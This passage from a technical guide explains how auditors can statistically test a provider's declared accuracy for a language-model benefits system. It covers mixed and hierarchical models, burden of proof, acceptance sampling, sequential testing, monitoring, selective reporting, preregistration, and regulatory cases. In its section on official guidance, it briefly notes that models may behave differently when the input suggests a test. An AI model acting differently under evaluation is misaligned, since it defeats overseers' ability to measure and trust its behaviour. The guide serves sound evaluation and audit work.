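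Keller and colleagues applied GLMMs to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared the intervals with those from a simple average and from a regression-free method that separates items and runs. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar estimates, but the simple average gave the widest intervals and the GLMM the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave much wider intervals than necessary because it treated the choice of questions as random.

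The GLMM's precision depends on difficulties roughly following the assumed distribution, and on results being independent once the model has accounted for ability and difficulty. As with prompts, the simple version fails if a system is unusually good at one category and unusually bad at another. The model then needs a separate ability for each category. If the provider had only one system to test, it would have much less information about difficulty and would probably gain less precision.

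The tester can check the assumptions by simulating new results from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. In each set of results, the tester can count how many applications the system gets right on all five runs, on four, and so on. If the real test contains far more applications with five wrong answers than the simulations do, the assumed distribution has too few hard items. The tester should also compare the GLMM's estimate with the plain average. A large gap is a reason to report the wider regression-free interval.

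The estimated difficulties can also expose problems in the test. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. When an item is unexpectedly hard for every system, its answer key is worth checking.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

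A hierarchical Bayesian model adds priors to this kind of regression and can estimate many groups together. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present software for such models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. For results in several groups, a basic model is

log(p_g/(1 − p_g)) = u_g, with u_g drawn from Normal(μ, τ²)

where p_g is the accuracy in group g, μ is the overall level and τ is how much the groups differ. The tester chooses priors for μ and τ, and the software calculates which values are plausible given the results. Larger models add levels for items, topics and systems.

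The main benefit is partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a small group towards the overall level. Suppose the benefits test includes only 20 foster-care applications, of which the system gets 16 right. On its own, this gives 80% with a standard error of 8.9 points. If overall accuracy is 93% and groups typically differ from it by 5 points, a simplified calculation gives the group's own result a weight of

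5²/(5² + 8.9²) = 0.24

The estimate becomes 0.24 × 80% + 0.76 × 93%, or about 90%, and its margin shrinks from ±17.5 to about ±8.6 points.

Partial pooling improves estimates on average if the groups are similar. But if foster-care applications are unusually difficult and the system's true accuracy on them is 80%, pooling hides most of the weakness. A provider that declares accuracy for separate groups should also publish the unpooled results.

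Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%), and its estimate of overall accuracy was roughly midway between the two. A plain average over all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The paper treats this average as an overestimate, but that is true only for users who give both kinds of task similar weight. If the mix of tasks in real use is known, weighting the two accuracies by that mix gives a more relevant figure.

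Seemingly technical choices, such as the priors in this example, can also greatly affect the estimates. The prior for the spread between groups puts 95% probability on values below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the coding and reasoning results are about 1.8 apart. With 20 answers per group, this prior would pull the two estimates strongly together, though thousands of answers can outweigh it.

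Testers can catch many of these problems with a few checks:

- A prior predictive check simulates scores before using any real results. If the prior implies that groups almost never differ by more than a few points, the tester needs good evidence for that.
- Convergence checks show whether the calculation has finished properly. The software runs several random searches, called chains, and compares them. The R-hat statistic should be close to 1, and there should be few or no "divergences", which are warnings of numerical trouble.
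- WAIC, a measure of how well a model should predict new data, lets the tester compare regressions with different groupings.
- Repeating the analysis with a wider prior shows whether the conclusion depends on the original one.

Good convergence is not evidence that the assumptions are right, because the software can compute the results of a wrong model very accurately. Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two systems as equivalent when one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is unsafe in small tests, where intervals are wide. An interval from 60% to 99% will contain the intervals of many systems with very different accuracies. To show equivalence, the tester needs an interval for the difference in accuracy that stays within a margin chosen in advance.

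### Matching the method to the data

The table covers right-or-wrong marking. Except where it says otherwise, the intervals are for generalized accuracy.

| Data | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| One run each on several hundred independent items or more | Normal or Wilson interval | Use Wilson if accuracy is close to 100% |
| One run each on a smaller set of independent items | Wilson, or Bayesian with a uniform prior | Use Clopper–Pearson if coverage must never fall below 95% |
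| No errors in n independent items | Upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate | Count items, not runs |
| Several runs per item | Standard error of the item averages, or two-level bootstrap | Never treat runs as separate items |
| Several runs, with a claim only about the tested items | Within-item variance divided by the total number of runs | The interval says nothing about new items |
| Items from many sources | Clustered standard error, with n* in the Wilson formula | Sources must be independent of each other |
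| Items from only a few sources | Ordinary standard error multiplied by the root of the design effect from earlier data | The earlier data must come from similar sources and systems |
| Several systems tested on the same items | GLMM | Compare simulated results with real ones |
| Many small groups | Hierarchical Bayesian model | Publish the unpooled results and test other priors |

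## Testing a declared figure in an audit

The main test gave a 95% interval of 91% to 95%, which contains the declared 92%. The auditor must still decide whether to accept the declared figure, and that depends on which party has the burden of proof and what it must show.

### The burden of proof

An auditor can require the provider to show that accuracy is at least 92%, or accept the declared 92% unless the test shows that accuracy is lower. Each rule uses only one end of the interval, so the whole 5% allowance for error goes to that end and the multiplier falls from 1.96 to 1.645. With a measured accuracy of 93% and a standard error of 1.02 points, the lower bound is 93 − 1.645 × 1.02 = 91.3%, and the upper bound is 94.7%.

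The declared 92% lies between the lower and upper bounds, so the system fails if the provider must prove the figure and passes if the auditor must disprove it. With 500 applications and five runs on each, the provider needs a score of about 93.7% or more to prove the figure, and the auditor needs a score of about 90% or less to disprove it.

A small test disadvantages whichever side has the burden of proof. Suppose a provider declares an accuracy of 92%. If the provider must show that the system meets this figure, a system below 92% passes at most 5% of the time, but a system above 92% often fails. If the auditor must show that the system falls short, a system that meets the figure fails at most 5% of the time, but a system below it often passes.

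| Applications, five runs each | Provider has the burden: a 93% system passes | Auditor has the burden: a 90% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 82% |
| 500 | 25% | 49% |
| 2,000 | 62% | 5% |

A provider that must prove its declared figure has a reason to test more applications or declare a lower figure. When the burden of proof falls on the auditor instead, a small, noisy test favors the provider, and a provider that controls the test could choose 100 applications for that reason. An auditor who accepts the burden should therefore insist on a minimum sample size.

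The provider should arguably have the burden of proof when it first declares the figure, because it chose the number and can collect the evidence. An authority that wants to impose a penalty should have to show that the figure is wrong. In either case, the auditor can report that the figure is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecided", and ask for more data if it is undecided. The verdict on the main test is "undecided".

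### Declared quality levels in acceptance sampling

Manufacturers have tested declared figures for decades. ISO 2859-4, an international standard, covers checks on a declared quality level, the share of defective items that a supplier states for a batch or process. Inspectors draw a random sample, count the defective items and compare the count with a limit. The standard's sampling plans favor the supplier by keeping the risk of contradicting a correct declaration below 5%.

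The standard also limits the risk of failing to contradict a declared defect rate that is too low. Each plan has a limiting quality ratio, and if the true rate is the declared rate multiplied by this ratio, that risk is 10%. Users can choose among three levels of the ratio, and a stricter level needs a larger sample.

For the benefits system, the declared defect rate is 8%. With a ratio of 1.5, the auditor would want to catch an error rate of 12%, or 88% accuracy. Running 500 applications once each and allowing at most 50 errors meets both requirements. A system with 92% accuracy makes more than 50 errors slightly less than 5% of the time, and one with 88% accuracy stays within the limit about 9% of the time.

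This plan tolerates a score of exactly 90%, so a pass means only that the sample did not contradict the declaration. For the same reason, ISO 2859-4 is not meant for deciding whether to accept a batch; other parts of the series cover that.

The random sample, the limit fixed in advance and the two stated risks also apply to language model systems. But the inspection plans assume that each item is simply good or defective, so they need one run per application. Five runs on the same application can't be counted as five items. The provider can also change a hosted system after the inspection, which a supplier cannot do to a delivered batch of bolts.

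### Guard bands

Metrology has a similar tool for measurements near a limit. Suppose a shaft must be at least 20 mm thick and the measurement is uncertain by a few hundredths of a millimetre. A reading of 20.01 mm could come from a shaft that is too thin, so the inspector can set a stricter acceptance limit, such as 20.05 mm. The gap between the two limits is called the guard band. JCGM 106, the international guide on measurement uncertainty in conformity decisions, calls this guarded acceptance. In guarded rejection, the inspector sets the limit below 20 mm instead, and so rejects only shafts that are almost certainly too thin.

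The two burdens of proof correspond to these two kinds of guard band. Setting the pass limit at 93.7% for a declared 92% is guarded acceptance with a band of 1.7 points, and setting it at about 90% is guarded rejection. Under ISO 14253-1, a standard for measuring workpieces, uncertainty counts against the supplier when the supplier is trying to prove conformity, and against the customer when the customer is trying to prove nonconformity. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that reports a pass or fail to document its decision rule and the associated risks. Auditors of AI systems could adopt that requirement unchanged.

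A guard band covers only the sources of uncertainty included in its calculation. Contaminated test items could raise the score by 3 points, more than the whole band, and nothing in the calculation would show it. Because the main sources of uncertainty differ, a workshop has to buy a better instrument to narrow its guard band, whereas the benefits provider can test more applications.

### Testing one application at a time

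A fixed plan can waste effort on systems that are clearly good or clearly bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War so that inspectors could stop testing as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

The auditor first chooses two accuracies to tell apart, here the declared 92% and an unacceptable 88%. After each application, the auditor adds a score, which is the logarithm of how probable the result is at 88% divided by how probable it is at 92%:

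wrong answer: ln(0.12/0.08) = +0.405

right answer: ln(0.88/0.92) = −0.044

A wrong answer moves the total about nine times as far as a right one, because errors are rarer and so are stronger evidence. If the chances of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting the declared figure are each set at 5%, the auditor stops testing and rejects the figure when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, or stops and accepts it at −2.94. The table converts these limits into numbers of errors.

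| Applications tested so far | Accept 92% | Reject 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 errors or fewer | 17 errors or more |
| 200 | 13 or fewer | 27 or more |
| 300 | 23 or fewer | 37 or more |
| 500 | 42 or fewer | 56 or more |

The test can accept the declared figure after 67 right answers in a row at the earliest, and can reject it after eight wrong answers in a row. It takes roughly 300 applications on average if the true accuracy is 92% or 88%. It takes longest, about 500 on average, when the true accuracy is close to 90%. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 600.

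Acceptance means the results fit 92% much better than 88%. It does not prove that accuracy is at least 92%, since a system with a true accuracy of 91% would pass about 79% of the time. An auditor who considers 91% unacceptable has to replace 88% with 91% in the test, which makes it many times longer.

The calculation requires the auditor to test independent applications in random order, running each one once. If all the housing applications came first, the test could end before it reached any disability claims. The score when the test stops is also a biased estimate of accuracy. For example, a test that ends after 67 answers, all of them right, shows 100% accuracy. The auditor should therefore report the verdict and calculate an interval that allows for early stopping.

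### Intervals for continuous monitoring

Suppose caseworkers check 100 random applications every week after the system goes into use, and each week the auditor recalculates an ordinary 95% interval from all the results so far. Each recalculation is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. The chance that at least one interval misses it rises from 5% with a single calculation to about 14% after five weeks and about 25% after 20.

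An always-valid interval, also known as a confidence sequence, avoids this. With 95% probability, the intervals at every moment contain the true accuracy, so the auditor can look as often as desired and stop at any time. One simple version for k right answers out of n independent applications includes every accuracy θ for which

P(exactly k right out of n, given θ) > 1/(20(n + 1))

The reasoning comes from a gambler who bets against the accuracy θ, spreading the initial stake evenly over all other possible accuracies. If θ is true, the bets are fair, and the gambler's fortune has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing twentyfold. After n results, k of them right, the fortune is the initial stake divided by the product (n + 1) × P(exactly k right), where P is calculated assuming θ is true. Once the fortune has grown twentyfold, the auditor can drop θ from the interval.

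For 465 right answers out of 500, the always-valid interval runs from 88.1% to 96.4%, compared with 90.4% to 94.9% for the Wilson interval. It is wider because it has to remain valid however many times the auditor checks the results. If observed accuracy settled at 90%, the always-valid interval would exclude the declared 92% after about 2,900 applications, while an ordinary interval planned for a single look would exclude it after about 860.

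Such an interval also describes average accuracy since monitoring began, so a year of good results can hide a recent drop. A cumulative sum chart reacts faster. The auditor adds up Wald's scores as before, but resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so that old successes cannot offset new errors. If the alarm is set at a total of 5 and accuracy stays at 92%, there would be roughly one false alarm per 20,000 checked applications, or about one every four years at 100 checks a week. A drop to 88% would set off the alarm after about 440 checks on average, which would take four or five weeks.

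Official advice on monitoring AI systems after release is still limited. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on the subject, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

### Changes that call for a new test

Some changes invalidate a declared figure before any drop appears in the monitoring results. The auditor and the provider should agree on a list of these changes when the figure is first tested.

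| Change | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| New model version | Full retest on unseen applications |
| New host, number format, prompt, settings, tools or extraction program | Paired comparison with the old configuration, then a full retest unless it rules out an important drop |
| New benefit rules or categories | New answer key and new applications |
| Different mix of applications | Reweighted score, with extra items from groups that have grown |
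| New grader | Fresh comparison of the grader with experts |
| Monitoring alarm | Search for the cause, then a test on fresh applications |

For a paired comparison, the provider should choose in advance the largest drop it considers unimportant.

An auditor may have to change graders for reasons outside their control. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, tested language models that recommended homes to buyers and used another model to judge the answers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), co-signed by 17 other organisations, describes the risk that the provider withdraws the judge model, which would break the whole procedure, and recommends a written plan for replacing it. The auditor should keep the outputs and expert marks from the last test so that a new grader can mark the same material.

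### Selective reporting

All these error rates hold only if the auditor sees every relevant result. If a provider reports only the favourable ones, even a sound calculation can be misleading.

The mildest case is reporting only the best of several runs. In the main test, the score of one complete run varies by about 0.57 points around the average for the same 500 applications. If the system's accuracy on those applications is 93%, the best of five runs would therefore score about 93.7% on average. Averaging all the runs corrects this.

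Undisclosed failed tests do more damage because they hide how many chances the provider had to pass by luck. Suppose a system's true accuracy is just under 92%, and the provider has to prove 92%. Each test on new applications has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of k tests passes is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five tests and 40% for ten. If the auditor knows about all ten and the system has not changed between them, it is best to combine their results. Otherwise the auditor can split the 5% across the attempts, as with repeated use of a held-out test set.

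Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 20 groups of applicants at a 5% threshold, and the system exactly meets its declared figure in all of them, at least one group has a 64% chance of appearing to fall short, assuming each group contains different applicants. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of groups. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is always at least as sensitive. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of groups, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. This limit is less strict, so the method can flag more groups.

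Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300. Bonferroni flags one group, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for possible weaknesses that the auditor will check on new applications, while Holm is better for a public finding against the provider.

A provider doesn't need to correct for multiple testing if it claims that every group reaches its declared level and has to show this for each group in a test at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one group falls short, and that group will pass its test at most 5% of the time. The provider does need a correction if it tests 20 groups and advertises the three that did best.

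### Registering the protocol in advance

These corrections all require knowing how many tests, runs and groups there were. Preregistration provides that information by fixing the plan before anyone collects data. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. It describes a process in which evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, and even draft the report of results, before they start setting up the model for testing.

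The protocol for the benefits system should state the population, the configuration, the metric, the groups, the number of applications and runs, the exclusion rules, the interval method and the burden of proof. A sequential test also needs stopping limits. To keep the applications secret and still be able to prove later that nobody swapped them, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing them, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

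Evaluators cannot foresee every problem, so they can change a registered plan. The marking program in one tax benchmark, for example, deleted decimal points, and marks made wrong by such a fault should be corrected even if the plan didn't mention it. The evaluators must date each change, give the reason and report the score with and without it, so that a reader can judge whether they changed the program because it was broken or because the score was low.

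Registration gives less protection against a provider that tests privately until it gets a good result and only then registers a test as its first. The audit can keep this private testing from affecting its result by using applications the provider has never had.

### What official guidance offers

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. It covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The comment period closed on 31 March, and no final version had appeared by early December. The final guide may have a different number, because NIST has since begun a new numbering series. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced a November draft on a different kind of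 evaluation, uses the number SP 2400-801.

The draft's section on analysis and reporting is the most useful to an auditor. Researchers at Princeton University, in their comment to NIST, describe its three practices as quantifying the uncertainty, sharing details and data, and qualifying the claims. The draft treats randomness in the answers and the choice of test items as two sources of variation that add together. It also warns that the analysis may leave out other sources, such as the prompt format. Evaluators should consider publishing results for each item as well as the total, and the draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

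The Princeton researchers wanted stronger warnings about claims. They thought a single run should never be used as evidence of reliable performance, and that a claim should specify whether people will check the outputs. NFHA asked for results by protected group and for recommended steps when a test shows a system is harmful or unfit for its purpose.

The International Network has finished its guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published on 23 July, describes it as the network's first best practice document. The guidance gives practical advice on running tests, such as starting with a small trial run and reading transcripts of failed attempts. Because models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, the network also recommends reporting any sign of this. The guidance explicitly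 excludes the interpretation of results, so an auditor can use it to judge whether a test was run competently, but not whether a result of 93% on 500 applications supports a declared figure of 92%.

Two broader frameworks help with planning. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the EU AI Act's requirements into questions for providers of recruitment systems (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). They stress that a provider building on another company's model remains responsible for the finished system, but may struggle to get the technical information needed to show compliance.

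Auditors still need a decision rule for accepting or rejecting the declared figure. Acceptance sampling and metrology have had such rules for decades, and auditors will probably have to borrow from them until the European accuracy standard exists.

### When authorities have challenged accuracy claims

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. The attorney general's office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

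A rate that low is extremely hard to establish. By the rule for tests without errors, the company would need about 300,000 independently checked summaries, none with a severe hallucination. Checking them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours of expert work. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, but unchecked summaries provide no evidence about the error rate.

Under the settlement, Pieces must either explain what any metric it advertises means and how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it earlier. It includes no civil penalties, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and considers its stated rate accurate, but the settlement did not determine the true hallucination rate. WilmerHale's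 *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) and Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) summarise the case.

The US Federal Trade Commission had a more direct measurement in its case against Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy for its tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the Commission's 2025 complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss, because the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. With a gap of 45 points, a test on a few dozen documents would have been enough to contradict the claim. The 98% figure may have been reasonable for academic papers, but Workado advertised it to people checking blog posts and web pages.

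The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. The order puts the burden of proof on the provider, as US advertising law generally does. An inconclusive test like the benefits system's would be a weak basis for claiming that a system is "at least 92% accurate".

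The two cases show that an authority is likely to ask first for a definition of the metric, the method behind the number, and test data that match the advertised use. Neither case was decided by a narrow statistical margin, so they show little about how an authority would treat a declared accuracy of 92% and a measured accuracy of 90%.

### A checklist for the audit file

An audit file should let another auditor repeat the calculation and reach the same verdict. It should contain:

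1. The exact wording of the claim, including the population, the metric, the denominator and the groups it covers.
2. The registered protocol with its date, the burden of proof, the accepted error rates and every later change with its reason.
3. The system's configuration: model version, host, prompt, settings, tools, extraction program and the version of the test code.
4. The sampling frame, the random seed, all exclusions, and a record of who had access to the test items and when.
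5. The contamination checks, with the kinds of leak that each one can and cannot detect.
6. The calculation behind the number of items and runs, with the variances it assumed.
7. The input, output, mark and time of every run, labelled as debugging, tuning or final test.
8. The answer key, the experts' disagreements and how they settled them, and the grader's measured error rates and logs.
9. The score and interval, the code that produced them, and the number of independent items and sources.
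10. The results for every group examined, including those the provider does not advertise.
11. A list of all other tests of the same system, including failed and abandoned ones, signed by the provider.
12. Any information that the provider or its model supplier declined to give.
13. The verdict of supported, contradicted or undecided, with the configuration and period to which it applies.
14. The monitoring plan, the alarm limits and the changes that require a new test.
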